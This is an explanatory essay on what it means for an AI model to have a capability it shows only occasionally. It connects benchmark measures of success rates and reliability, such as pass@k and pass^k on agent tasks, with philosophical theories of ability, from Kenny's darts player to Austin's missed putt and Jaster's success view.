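# What it means for an AI model to have a capability it shows only occasionally

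## Success rates and what "the model can do it" might mean

A capability of an AI model is something the model can do, such as translating a letter or issuing a refund. Companies advertise capabilities, and safety policies and laws attach duties to them. Most of these claims now concern large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. These models do not always get the same result when they repeat a task. A model may succeed in three attempts out of ten, or in one out of a thousand. Whether it "can do" the task depends on what "can" means and how often the speaker requires it to succeed.

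The number of tasks a model is said to be capable of can depend heavily on how often it has to succeed at each one. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) gave Kimi-K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, 507 business tasks, twenty times each. Kimi-K3 completed 476 of the tasks (94%) at least once, the highest share among the 18 models compared, but only 68 (13%) all twenty times. From the same 10,140 attempts, someone could cite the first figure to show that Kimi-K3 can do this sort of work or the second to show that it can't.

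### The Thinkingbox results

The tasks come from Thinkingbox, a Microsoft benchmark (a fixed set of tasks for comparing models). They take place in five invented organizations: an online shop, a hotel group, a car insurer, an online bank's IT desk, and the IT and personnel desk of a consulting firm. In a typical task, a customer wants to change an order or get a refund, and the model being tested acts as the support agent. It has a written company policy and tools to read and change the company's databases. A second, smaller model plays the customer and gives some facts only when the agent asks.

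When the conversation ends, a program compares the databases with the one correct final state. A refund to the wrong customer, a missing ticket or a duplicate record means failure, with no partial credit. In 30 of the tasks, the agent's last message must also meet a stated requirement, such as not revealing a confidential detail. The databases then go back to their starting state for the next try. Each run of a model at one task, ending in success or failure, is an *attempt*. The *success rate* is the share of attempts at a task that succeed under stated conditions.

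Li and colleagues report how many tasks each model solved in all twenty attempts and how many in none. The middle column below counts the remaining tasks, which the model solved in some attempts but not all.

| Model | No success in 20 | Some successes | 20 successes in 20 | Average success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K3 | 31 tasks | 408 tasks | 68 tasks | 57.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 147 tasks | 129 tasks | 231 tasks | 58.3% |
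| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 106 tasks | 160 tasks | 241 tasks | 66.5% |

Kimi-K3 and GPT-6 Astra have average success rates less than one percentage point apart, but their successes are distributed very differently across tasks. Kimi-K3 sometimes succeeds at almost every task but is reliable at few of them. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on every attempt at more than three times as many tasks as Kimi-K3, and failed every attempt at nearly five times as many.

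It isn't obvious whether Kimi-K3 or GPT-6 Astra is more capable. A user who can easily check the result and try again would probably do better with Kimi-K3. A company that wants to have a model handle refunds unsupervised would prefer GPT-6 Astra, provided it can find out which tasks not to give it. Claude Opus 5 has the best average and a perfect record on the most tasks, but Kimi-K3 succeeded at least once on 75 more tasks.

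The numbers also depend on a rather easy test. Li and colleagues point out that the simulated customer, unlike real ones, stays cooperative, never changes its goal and never misremembers its order number.

### Why the same request gets different results

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and a program then draws one at random according to those probabilities. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* gives this step, called *sampling*, as the usual reason ChatGPT answers the same question differently each time. One unlikely token early in an attempt may lead an agent to open the wrong customer record, and ten steps later it may be working on a different problem than in its previous attempt.

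A setting called temperature controls how often less probable tokens come up. In practice, output still varies between runs at temperature zero, even though the program always takes the most probable token. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran their tests at temperature zero wherever the models allowed it. They attributed the remaining variation to factors such as rounding in the computer's arithmetic and the number of other requests the server was handling at the time.

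Sampling produces different results from the same starting point, but changing the starting point may change the success rate itself. In *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, Lia and Roy Dipta (2026) added up to four hazards to each task in a simulated set of everyday apps, without changing the user's instruction or the correct outcome. For example, an acquaintance might write to ask for something the user didn't want, or a payment might fail without any sign of whether the money had gone. With all the hazards present, the average pass rate across 16 models fell from 69.5% to 31.3%, and Claude Fable 5.1's fell from 96.6% to 56.0%. Computing resources can also affect the result. According to Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, a Claude model gained 6 percentage points on a programming benchmark when the company removed the limits on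 those resources and changed nothing else.

A model's success rate can depend heavily on how the request is worded. In *Rephrase Before You Act* (2026), a study of models that control robots, one model succeeded in all 50 attempts when told to "fire up the stove", but in only 3 of 50 when told to "turn on the stove".

*Background conditions* are everything around a model that can change its output, including the prompt, the tools, the sampling method, the budget and any filters. *Elicitation* is the search for background conditions in which the model performs at its best. Somebody who had only typed "turn on the stove" would have reported that the robot could hardly do it, but a little elicitation would have shown otherwise. That phrase is an example of a *mask*, something that stops a disposition or ability from showing without removing it.

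### Pass@1, pass@k and pass^k

An evaluation, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines it, is a test in which an AI system receives an input and some grading logic measures how well the output succeeds. Because outcomes vary, evaluators run several attempts at each task. They usually sum up the results with one of three measures. For a single task with success rate *p*, and with attempts that are independent of one another:

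- pass@1 = *p*, the chance of success in a single attempt
- pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, the chance of success in at least one of *k* attempts
- pass^k = *p*^*k*, the chance of success in every one of *k* attempts

The second formula follows from the probability that every attempt fails. One attempt fails with probability 1 − *p*, so all *k* fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*, and the probability of at least one success is 1 minus that.

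If a model succeeds at a task 30% of the time, its chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts (pass@10) is 1 − 0.7^10, or about 97%. Its chance of succeeding in all ten (pass^10) is 0.3^10, or about 0.0006%, which is one in 170,000. Pass^k is demanding even for good performers. A model with a 90% success rate succeeds ten times in a row only 35% of the time, and a model needs a success rate of about 97% to have an even chance of twenty in a row.

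In everyday terms, a model *can sometimes* do a task if it succeeds in at least one of many attempts, and *can reliably* do it if it succeeds in all or nearly all of them.

These formulas depend on the assumption that attempts are independent. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) points out that repeated runs may share a hidden condition, such as the same prompt template, and that this changes both measures even when the overall success rate stays the same. Suppose the 30% task depends on a setup that is faulty half the time. When the setup is faulty, all ten attempts fail, and when it is sound, each attempt succeeds with probability 60%. The average is still 30%, but pass^10 rises from 0.0006% to 0.3%, and pass@10 drops from 97% to 50% because retrying helps much less when the attempts all fail for the same reason.

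Nobody observes *p* directly, so it has to be estimated. The simplest method is to put the observed share of successes into the formula. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) shows that for pass^k this "plug-in" estimate is too high on average, because when a number is raised to a high power, an overestimate raises the result more than an equally large underestimate lowers it.

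The published Thinkingbox figures use the plug-in method, which is why Kimi-K3's pass^20 is listed as 17.6% even though it solved only 13.4% of the tasks in all twenty attempts. A task with 19 successes out of 20 adds nothing to the 13.4%, but the plug-in estimate counts it as 0.95^20, or 36% of a task. Li and colleagues knew about this bias and accepted it because the unbiased method gives zero to every task with fewer than *k* successes, so it distinguishes poorly between weaker models.

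A model with a true success rate of 5% on a task has a 36% chance of failing twenty times in a row, so the 31 tasks that Kimi-K3 never solved may include some that it would have solved with more attempts. Anthropic also warns that when a leading model fails a task in all 100 attempts, the task itself is usually broken.

### What an average hides

GPT-6 Astra's pass@1 on Thinkingbox is about 58%, and its pass^20 is about 47%. If it had a 58% chance of success on every task, its chance of twenty straight successes at any one task would be about 0.002%, and the expected number of tasks with a perfect record, out of 507, would be about 0.01. In fact, it succeeded on every attempt at 231 tasks and failed every attempt at 147.

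GPT-6 Astra's 58% average mixes tasks it nearly always solves with tasks it almost never solves. Only 129 tasks lie in between, and it succeeded on those about half the time. Kimi-K3 succeeded 55% of the time on its in-between tasks, but it had 408 of them. Saying that a model "succeeds a bit more than half the time" therefore describes Kimi-K3 fairly on most of the benchmark but is misleading for GPT-6 Astra. This is why Milletarì and Kundu calculate pass@k and pass^k for each task before averaging. Putting the overall average into the formula gives a different quantity, which for GPT-6 Astra is far from the correct value.

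The gap between succeeding sometimes and succeeding every time also appears outside support desks. In *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026), Claude Opus 5 wrote programs for 17 engineering simulation tasks, with a pass@3 of 96.5% and a pass^3 of 77.1%.

### Measuring reliability separately

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton conclude from patterns like these that evaluators should measure reliability separately from capability (by capability they mean average accuracy). They compare two agents that both score 60%. One always succeeds at the same 60% of the tasks and always fails at the rest, while the other has a 60% chance of succeeding at each task. The first is much easier to manage, because its owner can learn which tasks it fails and avoid using it for them.

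Their proposal borrows from aviation and nuclear engineering and divides reliability into four parts: consistency between runs, robustness to changes in the environment, predictability of failure, and limits on the harm failures cause. They score the consistency of outcomes on a task as (2*p* − 1)^2, where *p* is the model's success rate. The score is 1 when the model always succeeds or always fails, and 0 when it succeeds half the time. They tested 15 models released over 24 months on two benchmarks and found that accuracy had risen a good deal while overall reliability had improved only slightly. They acknowledge that two benchmarks, with one software setup for each, are a narrow base.

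A model that succeeds every time is also perfectly consistent, so one could object that the problem will disappear as models improve. Rabanser and colleagues grant this for a model with 100% accuracy but reply that current models are far from that on realistic work. The Thinkingbox results support them, since Kimi-K3 and GPT-6 Astra have nearly equal accuracy but very different records.

Still, consistency is not fully separate from the success rate. On one task under fixed conditions, the success rate *p* determines everything else, including the consistency score. A model that fails every time also gets a perfect consistency score. Consistency is informative only across a collection of tasks and alongside the success rates.

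### Which success rate?

Anyone who says that a model can do a task is, knowingly or not, using a *success threshold*, the lowest success rate at which they would say so. Researchers set this threshold at very different levels. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) includes a problem in a model's "capability set" if the model solves it at least once in a large number of attempts, which sets the threshold barely above zero. El Filali and Bedar (2026) write in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* that a single correct output from an agent "proves nothing", and that an agent that succeeds once and then fails intermittently may be unacceptable even if its average is good.

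People may disagree partly because they have different kinds of ability in mind. Philosophers distinguish *general ability*, being able to do a kind of thing, such as hit bullseyes, from *specific ability*, being able to do it on a particular occasion, such as hit the bullseye with this throw. A hotel chain choosing a model for its support desk wants to know whether the model can change bookings in general, while a guest on the line wants to know whether it can change their booking now.

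AI companies' safety policies contain *capability thresholds*, which describe capabilities that trigger stronger safeguards once a model has them. These differ from success thresholds, which specify how often a model must succeed before it counts as having a capability. A policy can define a capability threshold precisely without including a success threshold. For example, if a policy names the ability to break into a company's network, and a model completes a simulated attack in three out of ten attempts, the wording alone may not settle whether the safeguards apply.

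More testing also will not settle what success rate is high enough. El Filali and Bedar distinguish evaluation, which measures how often a system fails and under which conditions, from risk assessment, in which an organization decides what it will accept. Evaluation can produce a success rate, but the threshold has to come from something like risk assessment. El Filali and Bedar also observe that regulators in Europe and the United States call for evaluation while leaving the choice of metrics largely to industry.

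It seems natural to set the threshold for a claim according to the claim's purpose. Anthropic recommends pass@k for tools where one success is enough and pass^k for agents that must behave the same way every time. It also describes tests that first measure "Can we do this at all?" and, once the agent has improved, measure "Can we still do this reliably?" Rabanser and colleagues make the required reliability depend on whether a person reviews the work. They write that an agent that succeeds at 90% of its tasks and fails unpredictably at the rest may be a useful assistant but unacceptable working alone. Both pieces of advice are for people who want the model to succeed. When the task is an attack on a computer network, a single success may be enough to cause harm, and a threshold meant to protect customers from an unreliable agent could hide that danger. Evaluating a claim that a model can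 or cannot do something therefore requires knowing which success rate the claim assumes and what should determine that rate.

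## The darts player who hits the bullseye once

In 1975 the philosopher Anthony Kenny imagined a hopeless darts player who hits the bullseye once in a lifetime. Kenny wrote that the player can't repeat the feat because they lack the ability to hit the bullseye. He used this example against the *modal analysis* of ability, the theory that being able to do something is a kind of possibility. On the simplest version of that theory, one success proves an ability, no matter how often the player fails.

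### Ability as possibility

Philosophers often explain possibility in terms of *possible worlds*. A possible world is a complete way things could have gone. The actual world is one of them. Another is exactly like it except that you overslept this morning. Something is possible if it happens in at least one possible world, and necessary if it happens in all of them.

Possibility in this wide sense is broader than ability. In some possible world you speak fluent Finnish, but that doesn't mean you can speak it. The modal analysis therefore counts only some worlds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) states it this way: a person has the ability to do A if and only if the person does A in some world (or set of worlds) that meets a condition C. Philosophers define C differently, so the analysis is a template for a family of theories. One proposal counts only the worlds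 that share our past and our laws of nature.

David Lewis (1976) and the linguist Angelika Kratzer let the context of a conversation determine C. Suppose Jane learned to ride a bike years ago, but a thief has just taken hers. If C holds fixed only facts about Jane's body and training, she rides in some of the worlds that count, so "Jane can ride her bike" is true. If C also holds the theft fixed, she rides in none of them, so the sentence is false. The first C fits a conversation about whether Jane ever learned to cycle, and the second fits one about whether she could cycle over tonight.

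A sceptic may agree that this is how people talk about ability but deny that it explains what ability is. It seems odd that what Jane can do should depend on what other people are interested in.

For an AI model, choosing C means choosing background conditions, such as which prompts and tools to allow. But whatever C is, success in a single world is enough. The robot-control model that rarely managed to "turn on the stove" would count as able to follow that instruction, just like a model that lit it every time. The modal analysis has a success threshold barely above zero because it treats ability as possibility, not because anyone picked that threshold to suit a purpose.

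### Kenny's darts and cards

Kenny argued that ability is not a kind of possibility, because it breaks two rules of the logic of possibility.

One rule is that whatever happens is possible. So if the actual world meets C, anyone who actually does A does it in a world that meets C, and is therefore able to do A. But Kenny says the hopeless player who hits the bullseye isn't able to hit it. Mandelkern (2024), in *Chance, Ability, and Control*, quotes a similar example from a later paper of Kenny's. Kenny could never remember how to spell "seize", so he guessed, and was right about half the time. He claimed that each time he guessed right, he spelled the word correctly without being able to. A 50% success rate evidently wasn't enough for him here, but the example doesn't show whether a higher rate would have changed his mind or whether he objected to the guessing itself.

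A defender of the modal analysis can answer by choosing C so that the actual world need not meet it. Some systems of modal logic allow this, including K, the weakest standard one. If the actual world doesn't meet C, the lucky throw doesn't show that the player has the ability to hit the bullseye.

That answer doesn't work for Kenny's other example. Given a pack of cards, Kenny can pick out on request a card that is either black or red, since any card will do. If he can't see the faces, he can't pick out a red card on request, and he can't pick out a black one on request either. The modal analysis, applied to a single world at a time, leads to a contradiction:

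1. Kenny is able to pick a card that is red or black.
2. So in some world that meets C, Kenny picks a card that is red or black.
3. In that world the card has a particular colour, so Kenny picks a red card there or picks a black card there.
4. So Kenny is able to pick a red card, or Kenny is able to pick a black card.
5. But Kenny is able to do neither.

Changing C doesn't help, because the steps are the same for every C. Using a weaker logic doesn't help either, because even K includes the rule that takes us from step 1 to step 4. Kenny concluded that ability is not any kind of possibility.

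In 1988 Mark Brown proposed a repair that keeps possible worlds but groups them into sets. In *Two Puzzles about Ability Can*, Willer explains that each set contains all the ways one action might turn out. A person can do A if some available action guarantees A, meaning that the person does A in every world in that action's set.

A draw from a face-down pack of 52 cards has 52 possible outcomes. The card is red or black in all 52, but red in only 26 and black in only 26. So Kenny is able to draw a card that is red or black, and the contradiction disappears because no action guarantees either colour. Similarly, the hopeless darts player's wild throw hits the bullseye in only a few of its possible outcomes, so the player lacks the ability to hit it even on the day of the lucky throw.

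Brown's change from single worlds to sets of worlds means that the person has to succeed in every possible outcome of some action, rather than in just one possible outcome. This is much like the difference between pass@k and pass^k. Some later versions of Brown's approach require only that the person succeed reliably enough across nearby worlds.

### Does success prove ability?

Under Brown's repair, "Mary can hit the bullseye" means that some action of hers guarantees a hit. "Mary cannot hit the bullseye" then means only that no action of hers guarantees it, so she might still hit it by luck. It should therefore be fine to say "Mary cannot hit the bullseye, but she might," but Willer points out that this sounds strange.

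*Abilities and Success* (Boylan 2019) adds two observations supporting the same conclusion. "I can't hit the bullseye on this shot, but I will" sounds incoherent. And once a bad player has hit the bullseye, it is hard to deny that the player was able to hit it on that throw. Both are easy to explain if anyone who tries to do something and does it was able to do it, a principle philosophers call *Success*.

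The Success principle is that anyone who does something was able to do it. It concerns specific ability, here the ability to hit the bullseye on a single throw. Kenny's darts example doesn't clearly test this principle because Kenny moves from one throw to repeating the performance, as Loets, in *Inexact Ability*, and Mandelkern both point out. A player who can't hit the bullseye again lacks the general ability, but may still have been able to hit it that once.

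Boylan has a better argument against Success. Suppose a player is sure to hit the board but can't control where, and the board is divided into a million tiny numbered regions. The dart will land in one of them, so by Success there is a particular region that the player can hit on this throw. But it would not be believable if the player claimed this before throwing.

### Three ways to require control

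Boylan's example suggests that ability requires control, not just a successful outcome. Mandelkern distinguishes three ways of building control into the meaning of "can".

In *Agential Free Choice*, Fusco (2020) places one modal operator, "necessarily", inside another, "possibly". On this account, a person can do A if it is possible that they do A and that their own powers make A necessary. A lucky hit fails this test because the thrower's powers did not rule out a miss.

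Fusco's model is a board of thin numbered strips. Each player has a margin of error, the greatest distance between the strip aimed at and the strip hit. With a margin of just one strip, a player can't hit an even number, because the dart might land on the odd number next to it, and can't hit an odd number for the same reason. Still, every throw lands on one or the other. A player with a margin of three strips on either side can hit a target seven strips wide by aiming at the middle, but not one six strips wide, because the dart could miss it wherever the player aims.

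Mandelkern uses Willer as the example of a different approach, which sets a threshold: the person must have a good chance of succeeding if they try. Willer's own view is slightly more complicated, because it makes an action available to people who understand well enough how to achieve its outcome. Ordinary speakers credit someone with that kind of skill when the person has a good chance of success, but Willer doesn't say how good the chance has to be.

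The remaining approach makes control a *presupposition*, something a sentence takes for granted. "Bill quit smoking" and "Bill did not quit smoking" both presuppose that Bill used to smoke. In Santorio's *Ability Modals as Causal Modals*, "Ava is able to hit the target" asserts that a hit is possible. It presupposes that if she does hit the target, some state of hers was sufficient to cause the hit, given ordinary background circumstances such as no sudden gust of wind. An expert's intention to throw is such a state, but a beginner's isn't, because chance also affects where the dart goes.

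Santorio supports this with an example in which Ava has bought a ticket for a fair lottery. "Ava is able to win the lottery" sounds wrong, but so does "Ava is unable to win the lottery". We would expect this if both sentences presuppose a kind of control that she lacks.

Santorio's condition deliberately doesn't mention agents or intentions, because people also say that steel is able to withstand a pressure of 100 tons. It is therefore fairly easy to apply to a language model. Suppose a model succeeds at a task in 30% of attempts because of random sampling. The model and its prompt are not sufficient for success, since the random draw also matters. But if one counts the draw among the background circumstances and holds it fixed, the model and prompt are sufficient in the attempts that succeed. Whether the model meets Santorio's condition therefore depends on whether one counts the draw as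 a background circumstance.

Mandelkern groups Boylan with Santorio, citing a later article, but Boylan's 2019 paper gives a different account. In that paper, a "can" claim is indeterminate, neither true nor false, as long as the person's available actions leave the outcome open. So when a bad player says "I can hit the bullseye on this throw", the claim is not true, but if the dart hits, it is then true that the player was able to hit the bullseye. This explains why the boast sounds absurd before the throw and why we seem forced to concede the ability after a hit.

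### Susie's one throw in a thousand

Mandelkern defends Success with a new kind of evidence, people's judgments about the chance that someone is able to do something. In one example, Susie is a small child who throws darts wildly and hits the bullseye by luck about once in a thousand throws. She will throw again at 3 pm. Mandelkern says the natural judgment is that there is a 0.1% chance she will be able to hit the bullseye then.

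If ability requires control, whether through Fusco's operators or through a threshold, that answer is wrong. We are certain that Susie has no real control over hitting the bullseye, so the chance that she will be able to hit it would be zero. Lowering the threshold to 0.1% would avoid this problem for Susie, but the same problem would arise for a child who hits the bullseye once in a million throws.

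Treating control as a presupposition doesn't yield 0.1% either. People tend to find a question confused when it presupposes something false. For example, it makes no sense to ask for the chance that Liam will miss another rent payment if he has never missed one. People pressed for a number say 0%. If they ignored the presupposition in Susie's case, they would be left with only the claim that a hit is possible, which is certainly true, so their answer would be 100%.

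The figure of 0.1% might come from simply confusing being able to hit the bullseye with actually hitting it. Mandelkern tests this with cases in which the two probabilities differ. If there is a 50% chance that Susie will throw, the chance that she hits the bullseye falls to 0.05%, but the chance that she is able to hit it still seems to be 0.1%. Similarly, a basketball player named Ginger makes 10% of her free throws and has a 20% chance of coming off the bench to take one. The chance that she will make the shot is 2%, but the chance that she can make it seems to be 10%.

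Mandelkern also uses these numbers to argue for the Success principle. If one claim entails another, the second must be at least as probable as the first. In all of these examples, the chance that someone is able to do a thing is at least as high as the chance that they try and succeed. Success would explain this pattern, because it implies that anyone who tries to do something and succeeds is able to do it.

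In Kenny's card example, it would be wrong to say either "I can draw a red card" or "I can draw a black card" before a random draw. Kenny thought both claims were false, but Mandelkern thinks each has a 50% chance of being true, which is too low to justify asserting it.

### How good is the argument?

The evidence is Mandelkern's own intuitions, an informal poll, and the judgments of a few Hindi and French speakers, who gave the same verdicts about Ginger in their languages. Such evidence is normal in this field, but it is weak support for a claim about what people in general would say.

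The questions may also have more than one natural answer. Mandelkern describes a man, Jim, who faces ten buttons. Only button seven turns on the autopilot, and Jim doesn't know which one it is. The chance that he can turn on the autopilot seems to be 10% if we think of him as picking a button, and 100% if we think of him as able to press button seven. This complicates the search for a theory, but it doesn't help the control view, since neither answer is zero.

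Someone who thinks ability requires control could object that people hear the question about Susie as an easier one, about how likely she is to hit the bullseye if she throws. The numbers for Susie and Ginger match the answer to that question. Mandelkern takes the match as evidence for a conditional analysis, on which being able to do something means, roughly, that one would do it if one tried. But we can't tell from the numbers alone whether "able" has this meaning or whether people are just answering the most useful question when success is a matter of luck.

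Mandelkern also offers a test without numbers. If "able" had a meaning that required control, it should make sense to say that Susie has no chance of being able to hit the bullseye at 3 pm, but might hit it anyway. Mandelkern can't find a sensible reading of that sentence. Defenders of the control view will find this harder to explain away, because it doesn't depend on how people handle numbers.

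The argument may not apply to Boylan's 2019 account. Boylan compares "can" claims to predictions about events that are still undecided, such as a sea battle that a ruler will order or cancel on the toss of a coin. On that view, "There will be a sea battle tomorrow" is indeterminate before the toss, but most people would give it a 50% chance. In the same way, "Susie can hit the bullseye at 3 pm" could be indeterminate now and have a 0.1% chance of turning out true.

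### Simple and intentional ability

Some philosophers think that both sides are right about different senses of "able". Alfred Mele distinguished *simple* from *intentional* ability in 2003. In the simple sense, people are able to do whatever they do, so someone who rolls a six with a fair die was able to roll a six. Intentional ability requires some control over the result, though philosophers dispute how much. On this view, Success holds for simple ability but not for intentional ability. Schwarz (2021) similarly argues in *Ability, control, and chance* that "ability" has a weaker and a stronger reading, and that only the stronger one requires control.

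Loets builds on Mele's distinction. "Able to do it" doesn't have to mean "able to do it intentionally". A speaker can say "I'm able to raise my voice by precisely 22.5 decibel, just not intentionally" without contradiction. People often hear it that way anyway, much as they assume that someone who is reading Shakespeare is doing so on purpose.

One of Loets's examples shows that the success rate alone doesn't determine whether people will say someone has an ability. Ann can press a button that sends a lethal arrow down one of ten paths, but she has no idea which. She wants to kill Bill, who is standing on path three. "Ann is able to kill Bill" sounds better than "Ann is able to shoot the arrow down path three", although both require the arrow to go down path three. People likewise prefer "Ann intentionally killed Bill" to "Ann intentionally shot the arrow down path three", as one would expect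 if they were tacitly adding "intentionally" to the claims about ability.

Mandelkern's test sentence is a problem for this compromise. If "able" often means "able to do intentionally", it should sound fine to say that Susie has no chance of being able to hit the bullseye but might hit it anyway. The 2025 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Mandelkern's paper as an objection to the idea that one sense of "ability" requires control, but doesn't resolve the disagreement.

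### What one success leaves open

Mandelkern writes in a seminar handout, *Ability vs. control* (2024), that "everyone agrees" one success does not show a general ability, and also thinks it very plausible that general abilities do involve control. A single bullseye proves little about Susie's ability because she is almost certain to hit one if she throws enough. Her chance of at least one is 63% in 1,000 throws and over 99% in 5,000. After she hits one, her chance on the next throw is still one in a thousand.

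AI capability claims usually describe general abilities. A company that says its model can issue refunds means that it can do so for future customers, not just that it has done so once. Such a claim covers both repeated attempts at the same task and different tasks of the same kind. Kimi-K3 succeeded at least once on nearly all the Thinkingbox tasks, which shows breadth across tasks but gives little indication of whether it would succeed on any one of them again.

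Some claims about AI do concern a specific ability. If a model finds a correct proof of a theorem, anyone who accepts Success must agree that it was able to find one on that occasion. Even hundreds of earlier failures wouldn't make the proof less correct, but they would matter to a claim that the model can prove theorems of that difficulty.

If Mandelkern is right, pass@1 is the chance that a model will be able to do a task on its next attempt. For a model with a 30% success rate, that chance is 30%. A success threshold is needed only for a yes-or-no answer about whether the model has the general ability.

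It may be better to treat ability as a matter of degree than to force a yes or no. Storrs-Fox (2023), in *Graded Abilities and Action Fragility*, discusses recent work that treats abilities as more or less fallible, meaning more or less liable to fail. On this view, Susie and a professional might both have some ability to hit the bullseye, and the useful question would be how fallible each one's ability is. A buyer or regulator deciding about an AI model would still need to say how much fallibility is too much, and neither Mandelkern nor the defenders of control offer a figure.

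## The good golfer who misses an easy putt

Good players sometimes fail at things they can do. In a footnote to his lecture *Ifs and Cans* (1956), the philosopher J. L. Austin imagined missing a very short putt and kicking himself because he could have holed it. He meant that he could have holed it in "conditions as they precisely were", not that he would have holed it on a better green. He also did not mean that he would have holed it if he had tried, because he did try.

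Austin thought that holing the same putt again and again afterwards would give him some reason to believe he could have holed it the first time. He also accepted something close to the Success principle that Mandelkern defends, on which one success shows that a person was able to do something. But on Austin's view one failure would leave the question open, because a human ability, he wrote, is "inherently liable not to produce success, on occasion".

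### The conditional analysis

Austin was arguing against a theory that goes back to G. E. Moore's work of 1912, which philosophers now call the *conditional analysis*. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, a person is able to do A if and only if they would do A if they tried to. Moore wanted to show that people could have acted otherwise even if earlier events and the laws of nature determine everything they do. Both can be true if "could have" just means "would have if they had tried". The theory also gives the right answer in most everyday cases, such as that you can lift a cup but not a bus, because only the cup would move if you tried.

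Philosophers usually decide what would happen if someone tried by considering the possible world where the person tries that is most like the actual world. If the person did try, that world is the actual one. Austin tried and missed, so it is false that he would have holed the putt if he had tried. On the conditional analysis, he was therefore unable to hole it.

One way to defend the theory is to apply it only to specific abilities. On this view, Austin had the general ability to hole short putts but not the specific ability to hole this one. But as Vetter and Jaster (2017) point out in *Dispositional accounts of abilities*, you would then have to conclude that you were unable to pick up a coin if it slipped through your fingers. Similarly, an AI model that succeeds in 99 attempts and fails in the hundredth would have lacked the specific ability on that last attempt.

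Keith Lehrer described the opposite problem in 1968. He imagined having a pathological aversion to small red sweets, perhaps because they remind him of drops of blood, so that he can't bring himself to touch one. He would try to take one only if he were free of the aversion, and then he would succeed. So it is true that he would take one if he tried, even though he is unable to. Distinguishing general from specific ability doesn't help here, because he seems to lack both.

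### Glasses that don't break

Some philosophers thought that Moore's basic idea was sound and that the problem was the conditional. They compared abilities to *dispositions*, such as the fragility of a glass.

A fragile glass can stand in a cupboard for years without breaking. It can even be fragile when it wouldn't break if someone hit it, as two well-known kinds of case show. In the first, which philosophers call *finking*, the disposition disappears just when it is about to show. For example, a crystal glass that is fragile now might turn into steel just before a blow landed. In the second, the glass stays fragile but a mask, such as styrofoam packing stuffed inside it, keeps it from breaking. Both are counterexamples to the obvious proposal that a glass is fragile if and only if it would break if someone hit it.

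Finks can also work in reverse. An electrician could fit a dead wire with a device that turns on the current when someone touches it. The wire would conduct if touched, but it has no disposition to do so now. Vetter, in *Are Abilities Dispositions?*, compares Lehrer's example to this wire, because Lehrer would gain the ability to take a sweet along with the ability to try. Vetter treats Austin's putt, in which a sudden gust of wind carries the ball away, as a case of masking.

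Michael Fara (2008) therefore replaced the conditional with a disposition. On his account, you have the ability to do A in certain circumstances if and only if you are disposed to do A when you try to in those circumstances. A gymnast on a rocking boat can keep the ability to do a handstand, just as a glass stays fragile in protective packing.

But Vetter added the gust of wind. Austin considered the suggestion that something must have caused his miss and made him unable to succeed. He replied that this idea comes from a modern belief in science and doesn't fit the traditional meaning of "can". If he is right, a person can have an ability and still fail when nothing prevents them from succeeding.

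A tester could remove the robot-control model's mask by rewording "turn on the stove". When a model fails because of an unlucky draw in sampling, there may be no mask to remove, and the tester may have to try again.

Lehrer's red sweets example is harder for Fara to explain. One could say that Lehrer has a disposition to take a sweet when he tries, but never tries. Fara answers that nothing has a disposition to respond to conditions it can't be in. On this view, a rubber ball nailed to a wall so that nobody can drop it has no disposition to bounce when dropped. Vetter and Jaster explain that Randolph Clarke (2009) found this implausible because a ball's bounciness shouldn't depend on whether it is nailed to a wall.

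Clarke also had a more general objection. Suppose the rocking of the boat would topple the gymnast, who can't control the waves or their effect. The gymnast is still competent at handstands, but it is not up to them whether to exercise that competence now. Clarke concludes that in an ordinary sense the gymnast may well be unable to do a handstand, whatever their dispositions. If Fara replied that his account concerns general ability, it wouldn't explain Austin's claim, which was about a single putt.

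### How often an ability must show

A disposition has to show fairly often. Vetter suggests it should make the outcome more likely than not, other things being equal. Abilities seem to need less. Usain Bolt's record for 100 metres is 9.58 seconds. Vetter and Jaster observe that he almost always failed when he tried to run that fast, yet people readily say he had the ability. Similarly, an innovative artist may produce something truly new only once or twice in a lifetime.

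Kenny wouldn't credit his darts player with an ability after one bullseye, but he thought a single performance might be enough in some cases, such as pushing one's wife in a wheelbarrow along a tightrope across Niagara Falls. Presumably nobody does that by luck. The success rate people require for an ability therefore seems to vary a great deal with the task, and a theory of ability should allow for this.

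### Jaster's success view

Jaster (2020), in *Agents' Abilities*, keeps the link between wanting to do something and doing it but replaces the conditional with a proportion. On this account, a person has the ability to do A if and only if they do A in a sufficiently high proportion of the relevant possible situations in which they intend to.

Jaster calls this proportion the *modal success rate* and distinguishes it from a *track record*, the share of actual tries that succeeded. A track record is only evidence of the modal success rate. For example, a model's twenty attempts at a Thinkingbox task are evidence of how it would do in other attempts, including ones nobody will ever run.

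On this view, we don't need a gust of wind to explain how Austin could miss a putt he can hole. If he holes it in nine out of ten relevant situations, he has the ability, and this miss was one of the other cases. The view also gives the right answer about the red sweets. If we hold Lehrer's aversion fixed, there are no relevant situations in which he intends to take one. There is then no high enough proportion of successes, so he lacks the ability.

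Jaster credits David Manley and Ryan Wasserman with inspiring the use of proportions. In 2008 they proposed that an object has a disposition if and only if it would respond in "some suitable proportion" of the cases where the stimulus occurs. So a glass can be fragile even if some blows wouldn't break it.

Because the modal success rate can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, abilities come in degrees. An archer who hits the target more often is more reliable, and so has the ability to a higher degree. But people also care about quality. Of two pianists who always get through a piece, the one who plays it better is the better pianist. Jaster offers a toy model that combines the two:

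SR = (*m* × *R*) + (*n* × *Q*)

Here *R* is the share of relevant situations in which the person performs at all, and *Q* (Jaster's *A*) is the average quality of the performances, counting a failure as zero. The weights *m* and *n* depend on what matters in the context. Thinkingbox gives no partial credit, so in effect it sets *n* to zero and measures only reliability.

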